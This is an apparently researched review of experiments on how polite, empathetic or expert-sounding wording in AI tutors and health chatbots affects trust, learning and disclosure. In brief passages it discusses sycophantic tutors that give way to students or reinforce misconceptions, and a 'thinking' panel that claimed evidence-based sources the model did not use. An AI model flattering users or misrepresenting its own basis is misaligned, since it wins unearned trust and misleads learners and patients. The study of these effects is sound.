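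One possible explanation is that people see agreement as flattery when it comes with praise, but as an independent opinion when the tone is neutral. If so, the prediction in *Charm-bots* may be wrong for chatbots that both compliment and agree. Sun and Wang's result also suggests that getting a tutor's tone right is not enough, because a tutor that avoids effusive praise could still win unearned trust by giving way to the student.

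### What a survey of trust adds

Brummernhenrich and colleagues found that politeness makes a feedback giver seem more benevolent, but they did not show whether this makes students more willing to depend on it. The survey by Pitts and Motamedi gives some indirect evidence. It covered human-like trust, which includes benevolence, and system-like trust, which rests on qualities such as reliability. The table shows how strongly each kind of trust predicted four attitudes. A coefficient of 0.5 means that if two students differ by one standard deviation in one kind of trust and are equal in the other, the model predicts a difference of half a standard deviation in the attitude.

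| Attitude to the chatbot | Human-like trust | System-like trust |
|---|---:|---:|
| Willingness to depend on it | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Enjoyment | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Perceived usefulness | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Intention to use it | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.71 |

Together, the experiment and the survey suggest that polite wording could make students more willing to depend on a chatbot by making it seem benevolent, but would do little to change whether they plan to use it. However, benevolence was only one part of human-like trust in the survey, and ability was at least as important. The coefficient of 0.54 might reflect students' views of the chatbot's ability more than its benevolence, and politeness apparently doesn't improve those views.

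The two kinds of trust were also hard to tell apart. Their correlation was 0.82, and they failed a standard statistical check of whether two scales measure different things. Few students scored high on one and low on the other, so the separate coefficients depend heavily on those few students. Pitts and Motamedi suggest that trust in chatbots may be a hybrid of the two, and leave open whether researchers should model it as one thing or two.

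The arrows in such a model are also assumptions. The researchers drew them from trust to the four attitudes, but students who already depend on a chatbot might come to believe that it means well. Students who are enthusiastic about AI might also give higher ratings on every question. The questions were about chatbots in general, not any particular tone, and students answered them after watching a short introductory video.

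The students' average ratings suggest that their trust was weakest on integrity. They gave one item on functionality 4.00 out of 5 and one on integrity only 2.83. Pitts and Motamedi recommend that developers address such doubts by showing where information comes from and admitting a system's limits, neither of which is a matter of polite wording.

### The politeness effect in older computer tutors

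Long before large language models existed, researchers were testing whether polite tutors improve learning. In *The Politeness Effect* (2005), Wang, Johnson and colleagues taught students to use a factory simulation. A hidden human tutor chose what to tell each student, software chose the wording, and an animated character spoke it. The character either gave direct orders, such as "Save the factory now", or used polite wording, such as "Do you want to save the factory now?" or a suggestion that tutor and student do it together. The researchers could therefore change the wording while keeping the instruction much the same.

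The 20 students with the polite tutor averaged 19.5 on a test of what they had learned, compared with 15.6 for the 17 students with the direct tutor. The standardized mean difference was about 0.70, which is large for a change in wording, but it was only narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04).

Most of the gain came from particular groups of students. Among the 13 who had said they preferred indirect help, those with the polite tutor scored 20.4 and those with the direct tutor scored 13.0. Wang and colleagues found no difference among students who preferred direct help or had no preference. Politeness also helped students without an engineering background (18.8 against 14.1) but made little difference to the nine who had one.

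These results call for some caution. Fifty-one students took part, and the researchers excluded some for technical problems, extreme personality profiles or being able to do the task without help. Excluding the most able students probably made the average effect look larger, since tone seemed to matter least to students who needed the tutor least. The researchers also compared many small groups, some of which would differ by chance.

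Bruce McLaren and colleagues then tested polite wording in a chemistry tutor that taught stoichiometry, the calculation of quantities in chemical reactions. Their first classroom test did not reproduce the effect. McLaren describes two further experiments from early 2009 in *How Much Assistance is Needed for Discovery Learning?*, a project page with preliminary results. One involved more than 100 college students in a university laboratory. Students who knew little chemistry did better with the polite tutor, by 0.73 standard deviations on an immediate test and 0.46 on a delayed one. Those who knew more tended to do better with the direct tutor, by 0.49 and 0.13.

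The other experiment took place in high schools. McLaren, DeLeeuw and Mayer (2011), in *Polite web-based intelligent tutors*, report that 132 students learned no more from polite hints, such as "Let's convert the units of the first item", than from direct ones, such as "Convert the units of the first item now". This was true on both the immediate and the delayed test. Students with little prior knowledge did not benefit from the polite hints either, but the students who made the most errors while using the tutor did.

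That last result may mean that politeness matters most to people who are often corrected. Wang and colleagues also found a clear benefit only among students who received at least 20 messages from the tutor. But both comparisons group students by something that happened after the tutoring began. If the tutor's tone affected how many errors students made or how much help they received, then within each category, students with polite tutors were no longer comparable to those with direct tutors.

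A third experiment looked at motivation as well as learning. Wang and Johnson (2008), in *The Politeness Effect in an Intelligent Foreign Language Tutoring System*, had adults spend two hours with software that taught Iraqi Arabic. Their results for the 50 people they analysed were mixed:

| Outcome | Polite | Direct | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total quiz score | 7.08 | 6.56 | 0.63 |
| Questions answered aloud | 5.08 | 3.64 | 0.04 |
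| Multiple-choice questions | 1.92 | 2.68 | 0.18 |
| Increase in confidence about learning Arabic | 0.85 | 0.37 | 0.045 |
| Sense of autonomy | 3.04 | 3.11 | 0.84 |

The polite group did better on spoken answers, which Wang and Johnson consider the hardest and most important part of the course, but it did not do better overall. Participants took quizzes only on the lessons they had completed and got one point for each correct answer, so a person who worked faster could score more points without having learned any lesson better.

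The motivation results only partly fit politeness theory. Self-confidence (positive face) rose more in the polite group, but people who read "How about we try it again?" felt no more autonomous (negative face) than people who read "Try again". Perhaps the polite group still read the question as an instruction.

The experiment also did not confirm which learners benefit from politeness. A preference for indirect help made no difference this time, although the questionnaire that measured it was very unreliable. Participants with less education did slightly worse with the polite tutor and those with more education did better, but neither difference was statistically significant. These results give little support to a general rule that weaker learners need softer wording.

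The two versions also did not always have the same content. One direct message was "No, that means 'This is a sergeant.'" The polite version dropped the "No" and told the learner that people usually find the question hard. That is reassuring, but it is also information, which may be what raised people's confidence.

### Encouragement from newer AI tutors

AI tutors can now tailor encouragement to what a student has just said. Results so far suggest that this affects students' feelings more reliably than their learning. *Micro-Level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (Sharmin, Abrar and colleagues, 2026) reviews an experiment in which AI feedback contained praise, encouragement and emojis. Students found this feedback more helpful than neutral feedback, and it left them less angry and less demotivated. It did not necessarily make them more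 engaged or improve their work, and its length made them less likely to read all of it.

The effect may depend on the kind of learning tested. Petrova (2025), in *An AI chatbot's feedback style can alter your brain activity during learning*, reports an experiment in which encouraging feedback was better for remembering facts, while feedback that made students reflect on how they were learning was better for applying them. Sharmin and colleagues describe what is apparently the same experiment, and add that encouragement did about as well as neutral feedback on deeper learning.

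Sharmin and colleagues' study used records from an undergraduate AI course, where students asked a GPT-4o mini tutor for help with programming assignments. The researchers used another language model to find 1,718 moments when a student was still confused after a reply. They looked at the tutor's next reply and at what the student wrote afterwards. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no association, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

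| Feature of the tutor's reply | Odds of apparent understanding | Odds of further confusion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Gives an example, comparison or analogy | 2.08 (1.23–3.51) | 0.52 (0.27–1.00) |
| Encourages or acknowledges difficulty | 1.03 (0.63–1.67) | 1.16 (0.81–1.68) |
| Each additional 100 words | 0.80 (0.72–0.89) | 1.10 (1.03–1.19) |

Students were about as likely to show understanding after an encouraging reply as after any other. They were more likely to show it after an example and less likely after a long reply. This is only a weak reason to keep warm wording short, because difficult problems may cause both long replies and continued confusion.

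The null result for encouragement is not strong evidence that it has no effect. Only 198 replies contained encouragement, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a fairly large benefit or harm. The tutor may also have encouraged struggling students more, which would hide a benefit. "Apparent understanding" included moving on to a new topic without further signs of confusion, which a student might also do after giving up. Encouragement could also help someone persist for a term without making the next message any clearer.

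*MathBuddy* (2025) describes a mathematics tutor that estimates how a student feels from text and facial expressions, then adjusts its teaching. Thirty people tried the tutor with this feature on and off, and were generally more satisfied with it on. The feature changed the teaching strategy as well as the tone, so their greater satisfaction can't be attributed to empathetic wording alone.

A tutor may also motivate students by helping them succeed. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested a tutor that responded to wrong answers with guiding questions. Participants resolved 64% of their errors with its help, and the results suggest that this made practice motivating and effective. Adding a personalised explanation to a standard one did not detectably improve learning. The experiment did not vary warmth, but it suggests that there are ways besides kind messages to keep a discouraged student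 working.

Students seem to value a gentle tone when they practise a language. De Brasi and Mongibello (in *AI and Foreign Language Learning*, a journal issue edited by Ferraresi, Mongibello and colleagues, 2025) analysed 72 conversations between Italian university students and two chatbots, ChatGPT and Pi. Both chatbots were polite and empathetic, and students reported feeling included and motivated. The study had no blunt chatbot for comparison, so the students may have liked practising without an audience rather than the tone.

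### Trusting a tutor and learning from it

Trust can help students learn, because those who distrust a tutor may ignore a correct explanation. It can also hinder learning if students accept an answer without working through it, or if a sycophantic tutor reinforces a misconception, a danger that *Check My Work?* (2025) raises. Learning depends on what students do with the feedback, which ratings of the tutor don't measure.

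In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with teaching experience to compare human and AI tutoring in primary-school mathematics without knowing which was which. The raters favoured the AI on engagement, empathy, guidance and conciseness. Its lead was largest on empathy, where 80% of them preferred the AI more often than the human. They judged the tutors' messages, so their ratings do not measure how much pupils learned.

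Students also do not necessarily learn more from feedback they prefer or trust more. *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026) cites a synthesis of 41 studies that found no significant overall difference in learning between AI and human feedback, although students tended to view human feedback more favourably. The results varied widely, and the AI and human feedback usually differed in content as well as source.

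*LLM-Generated Feedback Supports Learning If Learners Choose to Use It* (2025) found small learning gains that depended on how inclined learners were to seek help. Warm wording might encourage more students to ask for help, and this could be its most useful effect on learning, but the study didn't vary tone, so it didn't test this. Even if students disclose more of their difficulties to an AI teaching assistant, they may not learn how to overcome them.

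*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised LearnLM, a Google model designed for teaching. To measure learning, researchers looked at how often students correctly answered the first question of the next unit. Students did so 66.2% of the time after help from LearnLM, compared with 60.7% after help from a human tutor alone and 56.2% after a fixed hint. The difference between LearnLM and the human tutors could be due to chance. The trial also didn't test a colder version of LearnLM, so its results can't show how much tone contributed.

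Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, conclude that AI tutors can improve learning, but that there is little evidence on whether students remember what they learned or can apply it elsewhere. Better performance during tutoring may not last. In one randomized trial reviewed in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), almost all the benefits of AI feedback disappeared once students no longer had it. A student in that position might have good reason to trust the tutor's help but still be unable to solve the next problem alone.

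## Experiments on tone in healthcare and mental wellness

People who use a health chatbot usually have more to lose than students practising algebra, so it matters more whether a caring tone wins their trust. Several researchers have varied how a health chatbot expressed care while keeping its advice much the same. Caring words usually made the chatbot seem warmer but did not reliably make people trust it more, partly because some people found the words insincere.

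Most participants were not ill or in crisis. They imagined having symptoms, judged answers to other people's questions or logged an invented mood. Real patients might appreciate kindness more, or tolerate it less.

### Three ways of expressing care

Seitz (2024), in *Artificial empathy in healthcare chatbots*, asked 355 people to imagine having chest pain that spread to their arms and got worse when they breathed or moved. They answered a chatbot's questions about it, mostly by pressing buttons. The chatbot then listed three possible causes: muscle tension (7 in 10 patients), a problem in the upper spine (2 in 10) and a heart attack (fewer than 1 in 10).

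Seitz randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of a conversation. The versions were identical except that three of them included three or four caring messages.

| Version | Examples of the added sentences |
|---|---|
| Empathetic ("feeling with") | "I can well understand your concerns." Another message claimed to empathise with the user's situation. |
| Sympathetic ("feeling for") | "I am sorry to hear that." "I feel sorry for you." |
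| Helping | "I will give my best to help you." |
| Neutral | None |

The empathetic version combines cognitive empathy (understanding the user's feelings) with affective empathy (sharing them), because Seitz considers the two hard to separate in writing. The helping version offers help without claiming either. But when 177 other people watched recordings of the chatbots, they rated the helping version highest for overall empathy, at 4.95 out of 7, followed by the empathetic (4.57), sympathetic (4.45) and neutral (3.67) versions. The top three ratings did not differ significantly from each other, so an offer of help can apparently seem as empathetic as a statement about feelings.

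After the conversation, participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales. For warmth, they rated how warm, kind and friendly it was. For authenticity, they rated statements such as that the chatbot "was play-acting just to please patients", and agreeing with this one lowered the score. For trust, they rated whether they would follow the chatbot's advice without hesitation. This is close to trust as Mayer and colleagues define it, although nobody had to act on the advice.

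All three caring versions scored 0.56 to 0.71 points higher for warmth than the neutral version, but lower for authenticity. The neutral version averaged 5.45 for authenticity, the helping one 4.90, the sympathetic one 4.55 and the empathetic one 4.42.

### How the gain and the loss cancel out

Seitz used mediation analysis to estimate how these two changes affected trust. The method splits the effect of the wording into paths, each running through one impression of the chatbot. The size of a path is the effect of the wording on that impression, multiplied by the change in trust associated with a one-point increase in the impression.

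For the empathetic version, the published coefficients give:

- through warmth: 0.68 × 0.36 = 0.245
- through authenticity: −1.02 × 0.28 = −0.286
- both together: 0.245 − 0.286 = −0.041

The empathetic sentences raised warmth by 0.68 points, and each extra point of warmth went with 0.36 points more trust. But they also lowered authenticity by 1.02 points, and each lost point went with 0.28 points less trust, so the loss of trust linked to lower authenticity was slightly bigger than the gain linked to warmth.

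Seitz repeated the experiment twice. In the second study, 345 people used chatbots with a name ("Jan") and a photograph of a doctor. In the third, 361 people watched a video of a text conversation between a patient and someone they believed was a human physician. The table shows the same calculation for all three studies.

| Speaker | Version | Through warmth | Through authenticity | Sum |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
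| Plain chatbot | Empathetic | 0.24 | −0.29 | −0.04 |
| | Sympathetic | 0.26 | −0.25 | 0.00 |
| | Helping | 0.20 | −0.15 | 0.05 |
| Chatbot with name and photo | Empathetic | 0.23 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| | Sympathetic | 0.18 | −0.19 | −0.01 |
| | Helping | 0.21 | −0.04* | 0.17 |
| Human physician | Empathetic | 0.25 | 0.04* | 0.29 |
| | Sympathetic | 0.32 | −0.04* | 0.29 |
| | Helping | 0.22 | −0.02* | 0.20 |

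*The wording had no statistically significant effect on authenticity. Sums use unrounded figures.*

For the plain chatbot, the gain and the loss almost cancel out. In a direct comparison, trust also did not differ significantly between the four versions. It would therefore be misleading to say that empathy made people trust this chatbot more, even though it made the chatbot seem warmer and people trusted warmer chatbots more.

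Seitz had expected a human name and face to make the caring words less jarring. They did little for the empathetic and sympathetic versions, which still seemed significantly less authentic than the neutral one, but the version that offered help no longer did. That improvement may be due to chance, because a test on the combined data found no significant difference between the two studies in how the wording affected authenticity. The chatbots with a name and photo also seemed slightly warmer overall than the plain ones (4.90 against 4.72) and less authentic (4.54 against 4.82).

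None of the caring versions made the physician seem less authentic. People apparently find "I feel sorry for you" more believable from a person than from software. The comparison is imperfect because these participants watched a conversation instead of taking part in one, and because the physician took time to reply and gave only the most likely diagnosis.

The physician study also exposes a weakness in the mediation estimates. They predict that a caring physician would gain 0.2 to 0.3 points of trust, but trust barely differed between the four versions in the direct comparison. One possible reason is that Seitz randomised the wording but not participants' impressions of it. Some people may rate any health service as both warm and trustworthy, which would link the two ratings even if warmth did not cause trust. In the first study, controlling for general attitudes to health chatbots cut the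 coefficient for warmth from 0.36 to 0.22 and for authenticity from 0.28 to 0.17. The evidence that wording affects perceived warmth and authenticity is much stronger than the evidence that either affects trust.

These chatbots also followed a script and sent their caring sentences regardless of what the user reported. Seitz suggests that sympathy might seem more authentic if a chatbot expressed it only after correctly recognising how someone felt. Current language models can do this far better than scripted chatbots.

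### Claims to understand, to feel and to have been there

Other experiments support the idea that some caring words seem more false than others. *Empathic Healthcare Chatbots*, an earlier conference paper, describes an experiment with 403 people and five diagnostic chatbots. Expressions of emotion increased users' sense of social presence, the feeling of dealing with someone, but made the chatbot seem less authentic. Caring behaviour made the chatbot seem more authentic but reduced social presence.

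In *Does AI-Driven Empathy Work in Healthcare Marketing?*, Kim, Kim and Chung (2026) separated the two kinds of empathy that Seitz had combined. Their chatbot expressed cognitive empathy, affective empathy or none. Affective empathy made the chatbot seem less authentic, which in turn lowered people's satisfaction, their sense of being understood and their intention to follow its advice. This fits the earlier prediction about affective empathy.

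The best choice also depended on whether the illness carried a stigma. If it did, people responded most favourably to the chatbot that expressed no empathy; otherwise, cognitive empathy worked better. Perhaps people with an embarrassing condition want a machine because it will not react, and sympathy draws attention to the embarrassment.

A chatbot can also claim to have had the same illness as the user. *Collective Voice* (2025) compared a neutral chatbot for eating-disorder recovery with one that presented itself as a person who had recovered. Some participants trusted the recovered "peer" more for emotional support but considered the neutral chatbot's guidance more reliable. One said the peer's insistence on having been through "the exact same experiences" had reduced their trust. Others found the peer both relatable and credible.

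### What caregivers want from medical answers

None of these experiments shows how much tone matters compared with the rest of an answer. Huang, Cecil and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots*, with 191 caregivers of children in the United States. The researchers wrote 40 questions about children's infections and had GPT-4o answer each one in four styles: brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic. Each caregiver read two answers to each of three questions and rated, from 1 to 5, their satisfaction with eight qualities of each answer and with the answer overall. This produced 1,146 sets of ratings.

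Before seeing any answers, caregivers also rated how important each quality was. Over 80% rated accuracy and credibility as high or very high in importance. Nearly half rated empathy as low or very low, the worst result among the eight qualities.

Huang and colleagues then calculated how strongly each quality predicted overall satisfaction and reported the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 75% chance means odds of 3. Here, an odds ratio is the number by which the odds of a higher overall rating are multiplied when a caregiver rates one quality a point higher and the other seven the same.

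The last column of the table expresses this as a probability for a caregiver who would otherwise have a 50% chance of rating an answer at least 4 out of 5 overall.

| Quality | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | New chance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Usefulness | 2.53 (1.95–3.27) | 72% |
| Thoroughness | 2.15 (1.69–2.73) | 68% |
| Accuracy | 1.81 (1.38–2.36) | 64% |
| Readability and style | 1.75 (1.43–2.13) | 64% |
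| Credibility | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) | 60% |
| Empathy and warmth | 1.48 (1.27–1.72) | 60% |
| Clarity | 1.45 (1.14–1.86) | 59% |
| Comprehensiveness | 1.05 (0.82–1.33), not significant | 51% |

Empathy mattered more than caregivers had expected, but less than the answer's usefulness. Its odds ratio was about the same as that of credibility, the closest thing in the survey to a measure of trust.

These figures relate ratings to other ratings, and a caregiver who liked an answer may have rated it higher on everything. The accuracy rating measured how accurate the answer seemed, and the empathy rating measured satisfaction with the tone rather than how warm it was. A caregiver who dislikes sympathy from software could give a brisk answer full marks for empathy. The odds ratio of 1.48 therefore doesn't show that adding caring sentences would make people more satisfied. The analysis also did not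 compare the empathetic answers with the other three styles.

Caregivers also disagreed more about empathy than about anything else they rated. On a scale from 0 (ratings evenly spread) to 1 (everyone gave the same rating), Huang and colleagues measured agreement of 0.38 for empathy and 0.64 for accuracy. Caregivers praised an answer's warm or natural tone in 118 written comments, complained of coldness in 77 and found an answer too empathetic in 37.

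Eighteen caregivers, about 9% of the sample, rejected any empathy from AI. Some considered it "super fake" or patronising. Some resented the extra reading while they had a sick child to look after. Others trusted the medical content less, including one who wrote that a familiar tone "makes me distrust the information" because it sounded less like an authority. This last reaction suggests that warm wording can make a chatbot seem less competent as well as less authentic, at least to people who expect medical advice to sound clinical.

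Warnings to consult a professional divided opinion in a similar way. Caregivers often welcomed them in answers about doses or serious symptoms, and saw them as a sign of responsibility. When the question was routine, some found the same warning patronising or took it to mean the chatbot had little to offer.

### Politeness in a mood diary

Unlike medical answers, a mood diary contains almost no facts that people can weigh against the tone, so the wording makes up most of what the user sees. Bowman and colleagues built three chatbots that asked the same questions about a user's mood, day and sleep. The Direct chatbot asked them plainly. The Passive one used negative politeness, which acknowledges imposing on the user, and the Personal one used positive politeness, which shows friendly interest.

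| Stage | Direct | Passive | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "Rate your mood", from 1 to 5 | "Sorry to bother you, but would you mind logging your mood" | "Great to see you! Let's get logging." |
| Sleep | "How was your sleep last night?" | "could you write a little" about last night's sleep | "I'm curious to know how you slept last night." |
| End | "Log entry complete." | "That wasn't too hard was it." | "I hope to speak to you again soon." |

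Thirty-nine people aged 18 to 35 tried all three in different orders. Each time they pretended to be in a mildly pleasant situation, such as having finished work for the week. They then rated the chatbot from 1 to 7.

| Rating | Direct | Passive | Personal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Polite | 5.13 | 5.64 | 6.05 |
| Cares about me | 3.15 | 3.62 | 4.33 |
| Lets me express myself | 3.90 | 4.36 | 5.03 |
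| Trust | 3.33 | 3.64 | 4.21 |
| Want to continue | 3.79 | 3.97 | 4.56 |

The Personal chatbot scored significantly higher than the Direct one on all five measures. The Passive chatbot seemed significantly more polite than the Direct one but did no better on the other four measures, so sounding polite was not enough to increase trust. The difference in trust between the Personal and Passive chatbots was only just significant (p = 0.0498), and Bowman and colleagues advise caution because they ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons.

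Interviews helped explain the ratings. Many participants found the Personal chatbot warm, and some said it made them want to talk about their day. One liked the "I hope" at the end of a request because it seemed to leave the choice to them. But a few found it pushy, and the phrase "it would be helpful for me to know" made one participant ask what the chatbot was doing with their data. When a company's software asks a friendly question that would suggest interest coming from a person, users may suspect that the company wants the answer.

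The apology in the Passive chatbot's opening annoyed people because they saw nothing to apologise for, since users of a mood diary have normally chosen to install it. Bowman and colleagues suggest that users may not think a chatbot can threaten their freedom or self-worth. If so, politeness meant to soften a threat could make people wonder what the threat is.

The Passive chatbot's line "That wasn't too hard was it" came across as condescending. One participant pointed out that the chatbot would have sent the same reply to a user who had just described a terrible day or a fight with their mother. The problem is more with this line than with negative politeness generally, because the line assumes the task was easy instead of acknowledging that it might have been hard. A better-written Passive chatbot might therefore have done well.

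Some participants preferred the Direct chatbot because it was quick and behaved as they expected a chatbot to. Others liked the Personal one best overall but would have chosen the Direct one when they were busy or already in a good mood.

Bowman and colleagues did not recruit people with mental health difficulties, and none of the chatbots gave advice. Participants who said they trusted the Personal chatbot may have meant that they would tell it about their day, which is different from following its advice about chest pain.

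### "Thinking" that sounds caring or expert

Many chatbots now display text about their "thinking" before they answer, so researchers can change the tone around a piece of advice without rewriting the advice. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) had 234 people describe two of their own problems to a chatbot: a habit they wanted to improve, such as going to bed late, and a situation that had caused a difficult feeling, such as guilt after an argument.

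One group saw a panel in which the chatbot said it aimed to be empathetic, validating and non-judgemental. Another saw a panel in which it promised "evidence-based strategies" and reliable knowledge. The third group saw no panel. GPT-4o then generated a suggestion, using the same instructions in every group. The table gives average ratings over both conversations.

| Rating | Caring panel | Expert panel | No panel |
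|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Emotional responsiveness (0–100) | 49.1 | 39.2 | 35.2 |
| Understanding and trust (0–100) | 65.4 | 71.6 | 61.7 |
| Warmth (1–7) | 4.71 | 4.22 | 4.01 |
| Competence (1–7) | 5.29 | 5.58 | 5.19 |

The caring panel made the chatbot seem more emotionally responsive than the expert panel or no panel did, and warmer than no panel did. Only the expert panel significantly raised understanding and trust compared with no panel, though the difference between the two panels was not significant. Neither panel significantly changed perceived competence.

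Only one of the four questions behind the "understanding and trust" score was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, so the score may mostly reflect feeling understood. The panels also stayed on screen for five seconds before the suggestion appeared. Several participants took this pause as a sign of effort, so the wait could explain part of the panels' advantage over no panel.

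The expert panel's result is worrying for calibrated trust. According to the panel, the chatbot relied on sound evidence, but nothing in the instructions for the suggestion made it do so. One participant took the panel as confirmation that the information came from reliable sources. Expert-sounding words can therefore win trust with as little effort as caring ones, and possibly more effectively.

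Both panels also created expectations. Some people who had read about empathy and validation were disappointed by a plain, practical suggestion, and some who had read about expertise expected a more sophisticated answer than they got. In their comments, participants found emotional support unnecessary for a problem with a habit, and an expert tone cold when they had described a painful feeling. But in the ratings, each panel had about the same effect in both kinds of conversation. The mismatch may have bothered only a few people, who mentioned it in their comments.

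### Which words help, for whom and at what risk

Across these experiments, caring words did best when they did not imply that the software shared the user's distress. Offers of help reduced a chatbot's perceived authenticity less than sympathy did, and cognitive empathy did better than affective empathy. The Personal mood diary is a partial exception, since "I'm curious" and "Great to see you" also imply feelings. Perhaps people treat such phrases as ordinary greetings and take "I feel sorry for you" more literally. No experiment has compared the two kinds of phrase in the same conversation.

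Individual preferences may matter as much as the wording. If a sympathetic tone makes half of users trust a chatbot more and the other half trust it less, the average may not change. Such a split, like the one among the caregivers, could explain why Seitz's experiments found no overall effect. Bowman and colleagues describe a study of older adults who used a polite or a direct health display. Average ratings hardly differed, but in interviews most people preferred the polite display, some preferred the direct one and some had no preference. Huang and colleagues suggest letting users tell a chatbot which style they prefer.

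The type of health problem also affects what people want from a chatbot. In *Health Inquiry with AI*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave 48 people in China imaginary health problems to discuss with a chatbot. People asked more questions when the problem was embarrassing and expressed more worry when it concerned mental health. When the chatbot added empathetic sentences, people's messages were five or six characters longer, but how often they asked questions or expressed worry did not change significantly. Someone with an embarrassing rash may mainly want to know what it is and how to get rid of it, whereas someone who feels hopeless may first want the chatbot to understand how bad things are.

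How the level of medical risk changes the effect of tone is less clear, because none of these experiments varied risk systematically. Friendly wording raised trust in the mood diary, where little could go wrong, but caring sentences did not detectably raise it in the chest-pain scenario. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tested another low-risk use, an exercise coach, and found that people trusted the empathetic version more than less empathetic ones. But these studies differ in so many other ways that risk may not explain their different results.

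The caregivers disagreed about when warmth helps. Some found it most comforting when they were alarmed about a child. Others wanted a crisp, professional answer in an emergency and were happy with a friendlier one at other times. Bowman and colleagues support the second group's view by citing a driving simulation in which a polite virtual assistant improved the experience of normal driving but made it worse when something failed. A friendly tone can also lead people to rely too much on wrong advice. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), community health workers over-relied on a chatbot styled as a friend more than on a neutral one, and relied less on wrong advice from one styled as the health department.

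## Whether people feel safe to ask and disclose

A chatbot can respond only to what a user tells it. A patient who hides how much they drink, or a student who pretends to have followed a proof, will get advice about the wrong problem, even from an accurate chatbot. Psychological safety, or feeling safe to ask and admit things, is therefore worth measuring separately from trust in the answers.

People might feel safe with a chatbot because no human is listening, because the conversation seems private, or because the wording is kind. The reason matters for design. If people feel safe because they think nobody will ever read the conversation, for example, the company's rules on keeping data matter more than the chatbot's tone.

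### Feelings, intentions and what people reveal

Most researchers use questionnaires to measure whether people feel safe. A common one measures fear of negative evaluation, with statements such as "I feel worried about being judged". Others measure how comfortable people felt, or how willing they would be to disclose something. These questionnaires only measure feelings and intentions, so to measure behaviour, researchers have to count things such as the symptoms people admit to, the personal details they give or the questions they ask.

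Behaviour can also be a misleading sign of whether people feel safe. They may type more without asking more questions, as they did in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, or they may give false details.

Many people expect a chatbot to make little difference to what they disclose. *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys* (2025) asked participants whether there were topics they would rather disclose to a chatbot than to a human. Forty-four saw no great difference, 14 found it easier to disclose to the chatbot, and six preferred a human. One of the 14 said a chatbot "feels less judgmental and more private". Those who preferred a human mentioned the chatbot's lack of empathy and the fear that their information would become part of its data.

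### An interviewer with nobody behind it

The idea that people confide in machines because machines don't judge them is older than modern chatbots. The best-known experimental evidence for it is *It's Only a Computer* (2014), in which Gratch, Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California tested an animated interviewer called SimSensei. It asked people about their background, their symptoms and what they were proud of. It also nodded, asked follow-up questions and said things like "I'm sorry to hear that".

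The researchers told some participants that the interviewer was fully automated. They told the others that it was "like a puppet", operated by a colleague in another room who could see and hear them. In both groups, a hidden person chose the interviewer's responses in some sessions, and software chose them in the rest.

People who believed the interviewer was automated reported less fear of negative evaluation than those who believed a person was operating it (16.54 vs. 18.61). They also reported less impression management, which means presenting oneself in a flattering light (56.29 vs. 59.76). Whether a person was actually operating the interviewer had no significant effect on either measure. One participant who believed it was automated said, "A human being would be judgmental." Another, who had heard about the people in the next room, said, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't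 there."

The effect was probably modest. The paper gives a standardized difference of 0.75 for fear, but its averages and standard errors imply about 0.4. The researchers recruited 239 people and kept only 154, then dropped nine more sessions in which the software failed. Some of the excluded participants did not believe or remember what they had been told about who controlled the interviewer.

Both groups met the same sympathetic interviewer, so kind wording cannot explain the difference between them. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the other two causes, being judged by a human and having less privacy. Although the researchers promised everyone anonymity, a person who thinks a stranger is watching on a screen still faces both.

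*It's Only a Computer* measured only what people said about themselves. A companion paper, covered by the university's news site, USC Today, found that people were also more honest about their symptoms when they believed no human was observing. The topics were sensitive. Bowman and colleagues quote a request to describe something "you wish you could erase from your memory". They contrast this with an experiment by Ho and colleagues, who found that disclosing to a supposed computer or a supposed person had equivalent emotional effects. Ho's participants did not have to discuss anything embarrassing, so they may have had little reason to fear being judged.

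More recent experiments also find that people feel less fear with a machine. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026), in *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, first asked 199 people what they expected. On a seven-point scale, people rated humans' capacity to judge them negatively at 6.20 and AI's at 3.76. They then ran a series of experiments on support after a minor unpleasant encounter. In the first two, participants imagined that a supervisor had been rude to them, wrote about it, and heard a recorded message of support that differed only in its supposed source. In the third, participants described a real encounter and received a reply from either GPT-3.5 Turbo or another person.

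| Study | Participants | Human supporter | Fear with human (1–5) | Fear with AI (1–5) |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 600 | Coworker | 3.45 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 1,099 | Coworker | 3.21 | 2.80 |
| | | Hotline worker | 3.12 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 448 | Another participant | 1.74 | 1.39 |

People feared the judgement of a stranger on a hotline more than the AI's, even though a stranger, unlike a coworker, probably won't gossip. In the third study, fear was low in both groups, perhaps because people had little to lose by telling an anonymous stranger about a rude driver.

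Lower fear did not visibly change what people wrote. In the third study, Raveendhran and Foulk counted words that express negative emotion and found almost identical rates in messages to the AI and to humans (4.73 and 4.69). Rates for anxiety, anger and sadness did not differ significantly either. Such counts are a crude measure of disclosure, since "I was upset" scores the same whether the writer was the victim or the culprit. Still, people who report less fear do not necessarily write more frankly.

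Most of this evidence concerns health or personal troubles. A student afraid of asking a stupid question might feel the same relief with a machine, but these experiments did not test that.

### When the chatbot seems more judgemental

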